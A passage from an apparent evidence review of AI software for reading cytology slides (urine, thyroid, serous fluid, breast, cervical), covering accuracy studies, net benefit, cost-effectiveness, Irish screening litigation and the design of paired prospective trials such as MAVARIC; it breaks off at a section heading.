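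The external test covered 1,203 patients at three other hospitals, with AUCs of 0.928 to 0.963. But before dividing up the retrospective data, the team set aside all 284 patients who had cancer and a negative cytology result. PUCAS found only 105 of these cancers (37%), compared with 93.7% of the 670 cancers in the retrospective validation groups, which excluded such patients. If the team had split the 284 between training and validation in the same proportions as the other cancer patients, PUCAS would have found about 84% of the cancers in the validation groups.

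This matters most for the claim that PUCAS could spare patients an endoscopy. Wu and colleagues calculate that 138 of 240 people under surveillance for recurrence (57.5%) could have skipped the procedure. Five of those 138 had cancer, giving a negative predictive value of 96.4%. The calculation leaves out patients whose cancer had a negative cytology result, and PUCAS missed most cancers of that kind, so the true number of missed recurrences would almost certainly be higher.

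### Assisted reading of urine

In *Enhancing urothelial carcinoma diagnosis with artificial intelligence–integrated urine cytology*, Lajara, Cuda and colleagues (2026) tested AI-assisted reading at a US hospital that had no part in training the software. Two cytologists and a cytopathologist read 200 stored slides under a microscope, then twice more with AIxURO, a program that shows a gallery of suspicious cells. Each assisted reading used a different scanner. An atypical result or worse counted as positive, and the reference standard was expert consensus.

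| | Microscope | AIxURO, first scanner | AIxURO, second scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.3% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 85.7% | 82.3% |
| Suspicious or high-grade slides called negative, of 195 readings | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative slides called suspicious or high-grade, of 300 readings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median reading time | 104 seconds | 26 seconds | 29 seconds |

The software nearly eliminated the worst misses. Almost all the extra false alarms were atypical results, which can lead to an earlier check-up or more tests. But as with Genius, readers may mainly have lowered their threshold. Their $d'$, the measure used for the Genius sites, fell from 2.4 under the microscope to 2.1 with either scanner, so by this standard they became slightly worse at telling the two groups apart.

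The reference standard may have favoured the microscope. Lajara and colleagues kept a slide only if two experts agreed with each other and with the hospital's original diagnosis. For 72 patients, they had a biopsy from within three months. With biopsy as the reference standard, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 to 1.5 with the software, but only 18 of those patients counted as negative, too few to decide between the two results.

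The order of reading is another problem because everyone began with the microscope. If only suspicious or high-grade results count as positive, readers detected 150 of 195 such slides under the microscope, 146 with the first scanner and 168 with the second. The improvement in the last round could be due to the scanner or to practice. Half of the study's 12 authors work for AIxMed, the company that makes AIxURO.

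Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted Urine Cytology for Noninvasive Detection of Muscle‐Invasive Urothelial Carcinoma*, adapted PUCAS to predict whether a tumour has grown into the bladder muscle, which largely determines treatment. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.773 for radiologists using scans. The validation included 120 patients studied prospectively. The program may prove useful, but cytologists don't make this prediction, so the study doesn't show how the program compares with them.

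VisioCyt has gone furthest towards routine use. *Cancer de la vessie* (2025), a press release from the French urology association (AFU), states that VisioCyt Bladder has the CE mark required for sale in the EU and that some partner laboratories have installed it. Beudamed, a copy of EU device records, lists it as on the market in France. AFU is also collecting results from VisioCyt and three molecular urine tests in a national registry, without changing patients' care. According to FindATrial's *Testing a new AI-based urine test for bladder cancer detection*, a further trial aims to enrol 400 patients at 15 sites and test whether VisioCyt detects recurrences better than cytology, a comparison that the first trial's design ruled out.

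### Thyroid aspirates

The Bethesda System for thyroid samples shares a name with the cervical system but has six numbered categories: non-diagnostic (I), benign (II), atypia of undetermined significance (III), follicular neoplasm (IV), suspicious for malignancy (V) and malignant (VI). Categories III and IV are the most problematic. *Artificial Intelligence in Thyroid Cytopathology* explains that these results often lead to unnecessary surgery or delay.

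Reading slides more accurately can solve only part of this problem. A follicular cancer differs from a harmless follicular growth mainly by invading the capsule around it or nearby blood vessels, and loose cells don't show invasion. Showing that an AI matches an expert is of little use when the expert can't tell the two apart. Molecular tests are a more demanding comparison, but *Challenges and Opportunities in Cytopathology Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, found no study that used them as the endpoint for uncertain samples.

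The largest recent study has the more conventional aim of reproducing the Bethesda categories. Lou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning*, trained a program, AI-TFNA, on 4,421 samples from three Chinese hospitals. The program outlines nuclei, sorts cells into 17 types and then grades the slide. On 13,939 further slides from the same hospitals, its sensitivity was 85.4% for category V and 83.8% for category VI, and its specificity for category II was 97.1%.

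About one in six malignant slides therefore ended up in another category, and the harm depends on which one. Surgeons usually operate on category V as well as VI, so confusing those two may change little, while grading a malignant sample as benign could leave a cancer untreated. Per-category sensitivity counts both errors equally, so a study of thyroid software should also report how many cancers the software places in category II (benign).

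Lou and colleagues describe similar results on 2,153 external samples from four other centres, collected after the training slides. These samples tested the program on new hospitals and scanners but not on new preparation methods, because the external centres used ThinPrep or SurePath with Papanicolaou stain and the training set included both combinations. All the training slides were liquid-based, so the results may not apply to laboratories that smear aspirates directly.

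The program also adjusts each image towards a standard appearance, which raised sensitivity by 1.9 percentage points and specificity by 8.1. Lou and colleagues argue that conventional tile-by-tile colour correction works better on tissue than on scattered cells. This fits what Cai and colleagues found on cervical slides.

Adding BRAF mutation test results improved the distinction between benign and malignant nodules. Among thyroid cancers, BRAF mutations occur mostly in papillary cancer, the most common type, so the test probably helps least in category IV, where the main concern is follicular cancer.

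Wang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Deep learning models for thyroid nodules diagnosis of fine-needle aspiration biopsy*, combined retrospective and prospective testing at several Chinese centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends checking software that screens slides before a pathologist sees them for false reassurance, and testing it on aspirates with few cells. Testing on sparse aspirates is important because a nearly empty sample can score as normal, as it can on cervical slides.

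### Fluid from the chest or abdomen

The International System for Reporting Serous Fluid Cytopathology, published in 2020, has five categories: non-diagnostic, negative, atypia of undetermined significance, suspicious and malignant. After a malignant result, doctors need to know where the cancer started, because treatment depends on it. Pathologists usually work this out with extra stains and scans, but sometimes they can't identify the origin.

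The 2024 TORCH study tested software on this task, using images from 57,220 cases at four Chinese hospitals, 14,538 of them in the external test sets. The AUC for detecting cancer was at least 0.95 in every test set. The program's top prediction of the origin was correct in 82.6% of cases, and the correct origin was among its top three predictions in 98.9%. It also outscored pathologists who judged the origin from the same kind of images, and junior pathologists did better with its help. In practice, pathologists would also have the extra stains, so the comparison understates what they can do.

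Among patients whose doctors had not found the original tumour, those whose first treatment happened to suit the origin TORCH predicted lived for a median of 27 months, compared with 17 months for the others. However, treatment was not assigned at random. A cancer with typical features is easier for both doctors and software to trace to its origin, and it may also respond better to treatment, which could explain the difference. Only a randomised trial could show that following TORCH's prediction prolongs life.

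Later work on fluid returned to the simpler question of whether a slide contains cancer. The best AUC in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study, 0.883, is well below TORCH's, perhaps because TORCH had far more training data or easier slides. Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained the software on nine-tenths of one collection and tested it on the rest, so they had no external test. They also did not compare the software with pathologists, so their results help in choosing a training method but do not show whether software can match an expert.

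### Breast aspirates

Research on breast aspirates is at an earlier stage. In *A Multi-Center Breast FNAC Whole-Slide Cytology Dataset*, Jain, Patil and colleagues (2026) released 470 slides from 321 patients at 13 Indian centres. Pathologists labelled 7,398 image patches with the five categories of the Yokohama System: insufficient (C1), benign (C2), atypical (C3), suspicious (C4) and malignant (C5).

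The slides vary in stain and preparation, but all the scans come from one scanner model. Only 11 patients had an atypical result and 11 a suspicious one, so the dataset has few examples of the results pathologists most need help with. The team also excluded slides with few cells, although recognising an insufficient sample is one of the five tasks. Developers could use the collection to train a program, but they would need other slides to test whether it matches an expert.

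### Where each sample type stands

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) lists Genius as the only AI system for reading cytology slides that the FDA had authorised by April 2026. The list also includes a CellaVision body-fluid application from 2008, but classes it as a haematology analyser. AIxMed's brochure, *AI-Assisted Whole-Slide Analysis for Urinary Cytology* (2026), labels AIxURO for research use only.

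| Sample | Largest external test | Human comparator | Prospective evidence | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urine | PUCAS: 1,203 patients, three hospitals | Expert review of the same slides | VisioCyt: 319 patients; PUCAS: 400 patients | VisioCyt Bladder has a CE mark; none authorised in the US |
| Thyroid aspirates | AI-TFNA: 2,153 samples, four centres | Junior and senior pathologists | Wang and colleagues: several Chinese centres | VisioCyt Thyroid in development in 2025; none authorised in the US |
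| Chest and abdominal fluid | TORCH: 14,538 cases | Pathologists | No randomised trial in the studies above | No cancer-detection program authorised in the US |
| Breast aspirates | None in the dataset study | None | Slides collected prospectively, but no software tested | None authorised in the US |

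## Weighing missed disease against false alarms

Like VisioCyt for urine, software for cervical slides often finds more disease but raises more false alarms. Whether a programme should accept that trade-off depends on how badly each type of error can harm a woman and how many women it affects.

### What a missed lesion can cost

Missing a precancer does no immediate harm, because the lesion usually takes years to become cancer and often never does. The clearest evidence comes from a hospital in New Zealand that withheld effective treatment from some women with CIN3, mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s. McCredie and colleagues reported in 2008 that about 31% of the inadequately treated women developed cancer within 30 years.

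Nobody can tell in advance which lesions will progress. A doctor can usually remove a precancer in one outpatient visit, but cancer may require a hysterectomy or radiotherapy, and some women die of it. A panel from the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists reviewed the screening histories of 1,038 women in Ireland, nearly all of whom had developed cervical cancer. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review* reports that the panel found a missed chance to prevent the cancer or diagnose it earlier for 159 of the women, 12 of whom had died. The panel also disagreed with the original slide reading for another 149 women but did not think the error had affected their health.

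### What a false alarm can cost

Most women with a false positive have some weeks of worry and an uncomfortable examination. In TOMBOLA, a British trial from the 2000s, about half of the women who had a biopsy reported pain afterwards, and about four in five reported bleeding.

Most recorded biopsies in Hubei's AI-assisted screening programme found nothing that needed treatment. *Performance of a Full-Coverage Cervical Cancer Screening Program* (2024) covers 1.7 million women screened there in 2022 and early 2023. About 99,500 of them (5.8%) had an abnormal cytology result, for which the programme's rules required colposcopy. More than two-thirds of these results were ASC-US. Of the 18,261 biopsies on record, 89% showed inflammation or CIN1, and 1,956 showed CIN2+. Some biopsy results were unavailable, and some biopsies will have missed a lesion, so the true share of false alarms is uncertain.

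The most serious physical harm comes from excision. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kyrgiou and colleagues found that 10.7% of women previously treated for cervical disease gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 5.4% of untreated women. The risk was higher after deeper excisions. The studies were observational, and untreated women with CIN also had a slightly raised risk, so excision probably does not explain the whole difference.

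A false positive slide leads to excision only if later steps also go wrong, for instance if a pathologist overcalls the biopsy. But some correct detections also lead to needless treatment. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Tainio and colleagues found that half of CIN2 lesions regressed within two years without treatment. A program that finds more CIN2 will therefore find some lesions that women would have been better off not knowing about, which is another reason to report CIN3+ separately.

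### Repeat screening and repeated misses

A woman whose lesion is missed usually has another test before the lesion becomes dangerous. If each round of screening missed 20% of lesions at random, 4% would be missed twice in a row and 0.8% three times.

However, misses are not random. In *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology*, Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024) modelled Dutch screening, assuming that cytology always misses 12% of lesions, because they lie high in the cervical canal, and detects 96% of the rest. The table applies these figures to 1,000 lesions that persist through every round and compares them with random misses at the same first-round rate.

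| Screening rounds | Missed every time, if misses are random | Missed every time, Dutch assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 |
| 2 | 24 | 121 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 |

After the first round, repetition helps with only a small part of the problem.

Software could increase the number of lesions that screening misses in every round. A network with fixed weights always gives the same image the same score. The next round uses a new sample, but a lesion that sheds few cells, or cells of an unusual type, may well do so again. In manual screening, a different cytologist often reads the second slide and may notice what the first one overlooked. If a whole country uses one program, every slide is read by software with the same weaknesses.

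A program could therefore be more sensitive than cytologists in a single round and still protect women less well over a lifetime of screening. Suppose that in each round cytologists miss a random 25% of lesions, while a program misses 15%, including the same 10% every time. Of the lesions that persist through three rounds, cytologists would miss 1.6% all three times and the program about 10%. None of the comparisons described so far followed the same women through two rounds of software reading, so they could not measure this risk.

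HPV-first screening limits how many times an AI program can miss the same lesion. In England, a woman who still has HPV after about two years goes for colposcopy even if all her slides looked normal. The program can therefore miss her lesion only a few times before someone examines her cervix, provided that the HPV test keeps detecting the virus.

### A worked example

FDA reports that in the US study of Genius, sensitivity at the HSIL threshold was 7.5 percentage points higher with Genius than with manual reading, and specificity was 2.4 points lower. Nearly all of the gain in sensitivity came from one laboratory. The table applies these differences to 100,000 women.

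| | 1% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Women with the disease | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra detections | 75 | 750 |
| Extra false positives | 2,376 | 2,160 |
| False positives per extra detection | 32 | 3 |

Raising the prevalence tenfold yields ten times as many detections but barely changes the number of false positives, since most women are healthy in both columns. For any prevalence $p$, the ratio is

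$$\frac{\text{extra false positives}}{\text{extra detections}}=\frac{0.024}{0.075}\times\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The first column resembles the use of cytology as a first test for all women, while the second is closer to its use in women whom an HPV test has already selected. The same program could therefore be a poor choice for one group and a good one for the other.

### Net benefit

Whether 32 false positives are too many depends on how many needless referrals people would accept to find one more case. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure in 2006, called net benefit, that states this exchange rate openly:

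$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives among $n$ women, and $t$ is the lowest risk of disease at which referral seems worthwhile.

US guidelines recommend colposcopy for women whose immediate risk of CIN3+ is at least 4%. Among 100 women at exactly that risk, four would have CIN3+ and 96 would not. Accepting the guideline therefore means accepting up to 24 referrals of women without CIN3+ for each woman who has it. With the threshold $t$ set at 4%, $t/(1-t)$ is 1/24.

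At 1% prevalence, the 2,376 extra false positives count as much as 99 cases. The program finds only 75 more cases, so it leaves the women worse off by the equivalent of 24 missed cases per 100,000. At 10% prevalence, the extra false positives count as much as 90 cases, and the program finds 750 more cases. The benefit of the extra cases found equals the harm of the extra false positives at a prevalence of about 1.3%.

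This calculation is only an illustration. The accuracy figures come from an enriched set of slides graded by a panel, while the 4% refers to CIN3+ on biopsy, and many of the women counted as false positives might have gone to colposcopy anyway. The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Inputs from the Genius study | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Break-even prevalence |
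|---|---|---|---|
| HSIL threshold, all false positives | +7.5 points | −2.4 points | 1.3% |
| HSIL threshold, false positives on normal slides only | +7.5 points | −0.5 points | 0.3% |
| ASC-US threshold | +1.6 points | −1.3 points | 3.3% |

The middle row overstates the software's benefit. It leaves out women with false-positive results who would have had follow-up anyway, but still counts every extra HSIL result as a gain, even though manual readers had often called the same slide abnormal at a lower grade. The bottom row is the most relevant where any abnormal slide leads to colposcopy, as it does for women with HPV in England. Its gain in sensitivity is also the least certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 3.2 points. If the true gain is zero, the software adds false alarms without detecting more disease, whatever the prevalence.

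All three break-even points are well below 10%, so the trade-off looks favourable for women with HPV if these differences also hold for biopsy-confirmed disease. For women not selected by another test, whether it is favourable depends on which row's figures are right.

The break-even point also depends on the threshold $t$. Setting $t$ at 4% assumes that women below the threshold will be tested again soon and that clinics can see everyone above it. A country with few colposcopists might set it at 10%, which allows nine needless referrals per case and raises the break-even point in the top row from 1.3% to 3.4%.

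HPV vaccination will lower the prevalence of precancer, so there will be more false alarms for each case found. A cut-off that does more good than harm today may do more harm than good once most of the women screened are vaccinated. Vaccinated women may also need fewer tests. According to HealthDay's *High value program involves less frequent screens after HPV vaccination* (2026), a Norwegian modelling study found that less frequent screening is probably better value for women vaccinated by the age of 30. But less frequent screening also gives fewer chances to find disease that an earlier test missed.

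### Cost-effectiveness models

Net benefit leaves out money and staff time. Economists include them by estimating the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.

*Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted liquid-based cytology testing for cervical cancer screening* (2023), the main study of AI cytology, modelled 100,000 Chinese women from the age of 30. It compared 18 strategies: AI-assisted cytology, manual cytology and HPV testing, each at six screening frequencies. AI-assisted cytology every five years was the most cost-effective, at $8,790 per QALY gained compared with the next cheaper option worth considering. The study counted a strategy as cost-effective up to $30,828 per QALY, a generous limit equal to three times China's income per person.

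The result is fragile. It assumes an HPV test costs at least $10.80. HPV testing every five years becomes the best choice if the test costs less than $9.40, or if AI-assisted cytology costs more than manual cytology. Even at the original prices, AI-assisted cytology had only a 55.4% chance of being the most cost-effective option.

The model also sets the sensitivity of AI-assisted cytology at 74.1% and its specificity at 95.6%. That specificity is far above the 83.1% that Xue and colleagues measured for software alone in community screening, so the result doesn't apply to screening in which software reads slides without a cytologist. If sensitivity and specificity were both at least 10% lower than the model's values, the best strategy would be AI-assisted cytology every three years. More frequent screening can make up for a less accurate test, but it would help less if the software kept missing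 the same lesions.

Olthof and colleagues compared the older ThinPrep Imaging System with manual reading of slides from women with HPV. They ran the comparison in 198 scenarios, varying the cost per test and the chance of detecting CIN1 and CIN3. Detecting more CIN1 counts against a method, because it sends women to colposcopy for lesions that seldom matter.

Assisted reading was more cost-effective than manual reading in every scenario where it detected less CIN1 or saved at least €6 per test. With no saving, any increase in CIN1 detection made it less cost-effective than manual reading. With a saving of €2, an increase of four points was enough to do so. The differences in lifetime cost were small. Manual reading cost €209 per woman, and assisted reading cost between €9 less and €3 more.

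Better detection of CIN3 made almost no difference, partly because of how the study was designed. In the model, manual reading already found 96% of the CIN3 that cytology can find, so there was little left to gain. The model also included no scenario in which assisted reading found less CIN3 than manual reading, although assisted reading found 5% fewer cases of CIN3+ in MAVARIC, the large English trial. The results therefore can't show the effect of missing more CIN3.

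The model also used referral rules that the Netherlands has since changed. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of human papillomavirus (HPV) genotyping strategies* reports that colposcopy referrals and low-grade findings rose after the country switched to HPV-first screening in 2017. In 2022, the programme began checking for HPV16 and HPV18 in women with borderline or low-grade slides. Because fewer of these women now go straight to colposcopy, a false alarm from software should cost less than the model assumed.

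In England, the main attraction is saving staff time. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from IBMS, a UK professional body for laboratory scientists, describes a model by Wilson and colleagues based on 479,125 slides a year. In the model, Genius cut the time for reading and reporting each slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0, saving about 71,000 staff hours a year. The model assumed that Genius and manual reading were equally accurate and led to the same referrals, and it left out the cost of scanners, storage and training. IBMS acknowledges that this is not a cost-effectiveness analysis. It held a round table in 2024 with Hologic, which makes Genius.

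The assumption of equal accuracy leaves out a possible increase in colposcopy clinics' workload. If two-thirds of those slides were normal, and specificity fell by 1.3 percentage points as it did at the ASC-US threshold in the US study, clinics would see about 4,200 more women a year unnecessarily. The time saved in laboratories might still justify this, but the clinics would have to provide the extra appointments.

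The Hubei programme reported a cost of CN¥49 (about US$7) per woman screened. This is cheap, but the study did not compare its cost and results with those of another method, and some of its authors work at a Landing institute.

Breast screening has better economic evidence. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, based their model on a large prospective trial. In their model, replacing one of the two human readers with AI saved £31 per woman invited and gained 0.00019 QALYs, or about 19 healthy years per 100,000 women. As in the Dutch model, the case for AI rests mainly on savings, since the health gain is tiny. A small undetected loss of accuracy could cancel that gain, so the trial behind the model has to measure accuracy well.

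### CervicalCheck and the re-reading of old slides

CervicalCheck, Ireland's cervical screening programme, re-read old slides from women who later developed cancer and found that some of the original results were wrong, but most of the women affected were not told. This became a national scandal in 2018, and the government commissioned the RCOG review.

The reviewers reached a different result from CervicalCheck's for 308 of the 1,034 women with cancer. They concluded that such failures are inevitable in cytology screening and that the programme was working effectively, according to gov.ie's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*. They based this partly on a comparison with an English audit. The figures below, from a parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2019), cover slides that each programme had originally called negative.

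| Result on re-reading | Ireland | England |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 55% | 51% |
| Low-grade | Almost 15% | About 20% |
| High-grade | 30% | Just under 20% |

The Irish and English reviewers confirmed a similar share of slides as negative, but the Irish reviewers found high-grade changes 50% more often. The table can't show whether this is because the Irish laboratories missed more serious disease or because the Irish reviewers had a lower threshold for calling a slide high-grade.

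Hindsight affects both columns. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck review nears completion but controversy set to continue* points out that the reviewers knew the women had developed cancer and may have had more time per slide than a busy laboratory allows. This kind of audit also leaves out everyone who stayed healthy, so it can't measure a screening programme's sensitivity or specificity. If a manufacturer's AI program flagged many of the same slides that cytologists had passed, this would prove little unless the program also read normal slides, mixed in at a realistic rate, with the same cut-off.

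### The Morrissey judgment

Courts ask whether the person who read the slide was negligent, not whether the result was wrong. The leading Irish case concerned Ruth Morrissey, who had smear tests in 2009 and 2012 and later developed cancer. The Journal's *HSE and two laboratories lose Supreme Court appeal against Ruth Morrissey* reports that the High Court found one laboratory negligent over the first slide and another at fault for not ensuring that the second sample was adequate, so repeat screening failed her because of two different mistakes.

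The court awarded about €2.15 million. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, the court awarded a further €10,000 against the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the programme, for not telling her the results of the audit.

The High Court judge had written that a screener needs "absolute confidence" before passing a slide as negative. Doctors feared that this standard would make screening unworkable. The Irish Times' *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’* reports that a lawyer for Quest Diagnostics, one of the laboratories, argued it would lead to more false positives and repeat tests. In the earlier calculation, the standard would push $t$ towards zero, because no number of false alarms would be too many to prevent a missed case.

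The Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in March 2020 but rejected that reading of the law. According to The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed*, the Chief Justice held that the usual test for professional negligence applied. The court must ask whether a reasonably competent screener could have given a clear result, considering both the adequacy of the sample and the absence of suspicious material. Hough (2020), a solicitor, explains that the profession sets the standard and the court only hears evidence of what it is. A miss is therefore not automatically negligent, though a screener who passes a slide despite real doubt about it is in a weak legal position.

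The same alarm had followed an English case in 1999. Business Post's *The Morrissey judgment and the ‘absolute confidence’ test* describes a newspaper's warning that the ruling might destroy the screening programme, but English screening continued. Lawsuits probably still push laboratories towards caution, because a woman whose cancer they missed is much more likely to sue than one who had a needless colposcopy. The Irish Times' *CervicalCheck claims cost State nearly €19m* (2026) reports that damages made up €6.6 million of that total, only about a third.

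Ireland's national screening laboratory is now testing Genius on anonymised samples. In *Exploring AI in cervical screening*, Wright (2026) writes that laboratory staff would still examine the cells and make every clinical decision. If a gallery left out the abnormal cells and a cytologist reported the slide as negative, a court applying the Morrissey test would presumably ask whether a competent screener would have searched the rest of the image. The answer would depend on what the profession regarded as normal practice with such a system, and on whether the laboratory had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

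## Designing a prospective trial

The break-even points above depend on how much extra disease a program would find in ordinary screening. Researchers can't measure that with slides selected from an archive, but they can with a prospective study, which enrols women as they attend screening and records each result before anyone knows who has disease. Testing usually has three stages. A laboratory first runs the software alongside routine care without acting on its results, then reads every woman's slide both with and without the software, and finally randomises women between the old screening pathway and the new one. The last stage is by far the most expensive, and some uses of software don't need it.

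### Silent running

In silent running, the laboratory scans its slides and the software scores them, but nobody involved in a woman's care sees the result. This shows whether the system works under the laboratory's own conditions, including how many slides it fails to read and whether it flags roughly the share expected from earlier studies. With 3,000 slides, a laboratory can measure a 3% failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. It can also use these slides to set the cut-off, as long as none appear in the later test.

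Running the software silently, without its results affecting care, reveals little about missed disease. If the software flags a slide that the cytologist called negative, the woman usually has no biopsy, so nobody learns which result was right. Researchers can partly solve this by running the software on old images and checking what later happened to the women. Imperial College London describes such a study as the first of three parts in an evaluation of Google's mammography software. It covered 115,973 breast scans from 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The software detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. Cytology laboratories could do the same with stored slides, although stain fades with age.

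The protocol also needs a safety rule, because staff can hardly ignore a slide that the software scores as HSIL when the routine report is negative. A senior cytologist could re-read such slides once the routine result is final, and the study would still use the original result for its comparison.

Silent running is enough when the only doubt is technical, such as whether a program already tested on similar slides runs properly on a new scanner of the same model. It isn't enough to show that the program finds as much disease as cytologists do.

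### Reading every slide both ways

In a paired study, one cytologist reads each slide in the usual way, and either a second cytologist reads it with the software or the software reads it alone. The two readings are independent, and the woman is referred for colposcopy if either result warrants it. Any disease she has is at least as likely to be found as in routine care, though she is slightly more likely to have an unnecessary colposcopy. Because both methods are tested on the same slides, differences between patients can't explain a difference in the methods' results.

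A paired study shows whether the new method finds as much precancer as the old one, and how many false alarms it raises. That is sufficient if the software replaces one reading and everything after it stays the same. It can't show what would happen to women if the new reading were the only one. Doctors treat any lesion that either method finds, so nobody sees what would have happened to a lesion that one method missed if the other hadn't found it.

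### How many women a paired study needs

Sensitivity is measured only in women with disease, and the difference in sensitivity between the two methods depends only on the diseased women whom one method detects and the other misses. Let $n$ be the number of diseased women, and let the discordance $d$ be the share of them whom only one method detects. If the two methods are equally sensitive, the measured difference will vary around zero with a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

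To pass, the measured loss must be at least 1.96 standard errors smaller than the margin $m$. For a trial to pass 80% of the time, the margin has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. Setting $m$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

With 10% discordance and a margin of five percentage points, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 314. The table also shows how many women would have to take part. Its last column assumes that 12.5% of women with HPV have CIN2+, as in the Chinese county described at the start.

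| Discordance | Margin | Women with disease | All women screened, 1% with disease | Women with HPV, 12.5% with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 314 | 31,400 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 5 points | 628 | 62,800 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,960 | 196,000 | 15,700 |
| 20% | 2 points | 3,920 | 392,000 | 31,400 |

Narrowing the margin from five points to two makes the trial about six times as large. HPV-first screening makes the trial much cheaper, because the laboratory has to read only 2,500 slides twice instead of 31,400. The programme would still have to test about 25,000 women for HPV to obtain those 2,500 slides.

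These numbers are optimistic because they assume that the software is exactly as sensitive as the cytologists. If it is one percentage point less sensitive, the trial in the first row needs about 490 women with disease and the one in the third needs 7,840. The discordance is also a guess. Two methods that each detect 85% of cases would disagree on about 26% of them if their misses were unrelated, but on very few if they missed mostly the same women.

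Screening 31,400 women would yield an average of 314 cases, so about half of such trials would fall short of that target. Screening about 35,000 would give a 97.5% chance of reaching it. The formula also assumes that the study identifies every woman with disease, but some women will miss their colposcopy. In the paired arm of MAVARIC, the English trial of machine-assisted reading, 192 women did not attend and 2,411 had a known result. Allowing for a similar loss raises the total to nearly 38,000.

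Testing specificity requires far fewer women than testing sensitivity. In MAVARIC, the two methods disagreed on 1.0% of women without CIN2+. At that rate, a trial with a margin of one percentage point would require 784 such women.

### MAVARIC as a model

MAVARIC is still the best example of a paired study in cervical cytology. It first randomised general practices and clinics to ThinPrep or SurePath, each with its own imaging machine, and then randomised individual slides to manual reading alone or to both manual and machine-assisted reading.

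The manual-only group was there mainly to keep the cytologists blinded. If every slide had been due for a second reading, they would have known that someone was checking their work and might have read differently. Staff also removed the slide-marking pen from the machine's microscope and put slides back in numerical order after the machine-assisted reading. They stained every ThinPrep slide in the laboratory with the darker stain that the machine requires, so that the cytologists could not identify the trial slides by colour.

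Kitchener and colleagues planned for 20% discordance and a five-point margin. The formula gives 628 women with CIN2+, and they aimed for about 630. They ended up with 707:

| | Machine-assisted positive | Machine-assisted negative |
|---|---|---|
| Manual positive | 577 | 83 |
| Manual negative | 31 | 16 |

Machine-assisted reading found 608 cases and manual reading found 660, so the relative sensitivity was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The report's executive summary prints the lower limit as 0.85, but these counts give 0.89. With discordance at 16.1%, 505 cases would have been enough, so a shortage of cases does not explain why the machines failed.

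In *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues estimated that sensitivity was 6.3 percentage points lower with automation-assisted reading than with manual reading (confidence interval about 4.0 to 8.7), assuming that manual reading detects 79% of cases. Assisted reading was therefore less sensitive and did not meet the five-point margin, although the true loss could have been slightly under five points.

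The 79% figure came from other research because the trial could not measure it. If it is right, about 140 women in the paired arm had CIN2+ that both readings missed. The trial found only 16 of them, since women with two negative results did not normally go to colposcopy.

For CIN3+, manual reading found 18 more cases but also produced 294 more false positives, or about 16 for each extra case. That is fewer than the 24 implied by the US threshold for colposcopy, so by that standard the extra referrals were justified.

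The savings were too small to make up for the missed disease. Cytologists read 19 or 20 slides an hour with the machines and eight or nine without, but other duties, such as rapidly re-checking negative slides, reduced the gain over a full day. Kitchener and colleagues calculated a cost of £2,892 per case of CIN2+ found with the machines and £2,838 without. Even this comparison assumed that the machines ran at full capacity, which would have required more slides than English laboratories were handling. The researchers recommended against introducing the machines.

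A Scottish trial from the same period reached the opposite conclusion. According to Kitchener and colleagues, it randomised about 110,000 samples to manual reading or the ThinPrep Imaging System, and its researchers judged the machine safe. High-grade results were similarly common, at 1.38% with manual reading and 1.45% with the machine. But the trial's outcome was cytology grades, not biopsy results, and nobody read the same slide both ways.

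Comparing separate groups of women is also a weak way to detect missed lesions. In MAVARIC, doctors found CIN2+ in 1.62% of women whose slides were read only manually and 1.46% of those whose slides had both manual and automation-assisted readings, although two readings should find more disease than one. The difference was compatible with chance. Detecting an 8% relative drop from 1.62% would take about 143,000 women in each group.

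### What has changed since MAVARIC

In about a quarter of the disagreements that MAVARIC's reviewers re-examined, the areas the machine selected showed no abnormal cells. In some others, the abnormal cells were at the edge of the selected area. Current programs search the whole image and usually centre each picture on a suspicious cell, which should prevent some of these errors. The more common error was failing to recognise abnormal cells that the machine had shown. This was no less common at the end of the three years than at the start, so inexperience with the machines was probably not the cause.

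England switched to HPV-first screening in 2019, according to LSHTM. This also changed the slides being read, so MAVARIC's 8% loss is a poor predictor of how a current system would perform there.

A new trial could copy most of MAVARIC's design but should give each method its own final result. When both first readings of a slide were abnormal, the MAVARIC researchers did not have a pathologist grade it separately for each method, assuming the final grade would be the same. This was reasonable for machines that only selected areas of the slide to examine, but current software may also suggest a grade and so influence the pathologist.

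### What the protocol should fix in advance

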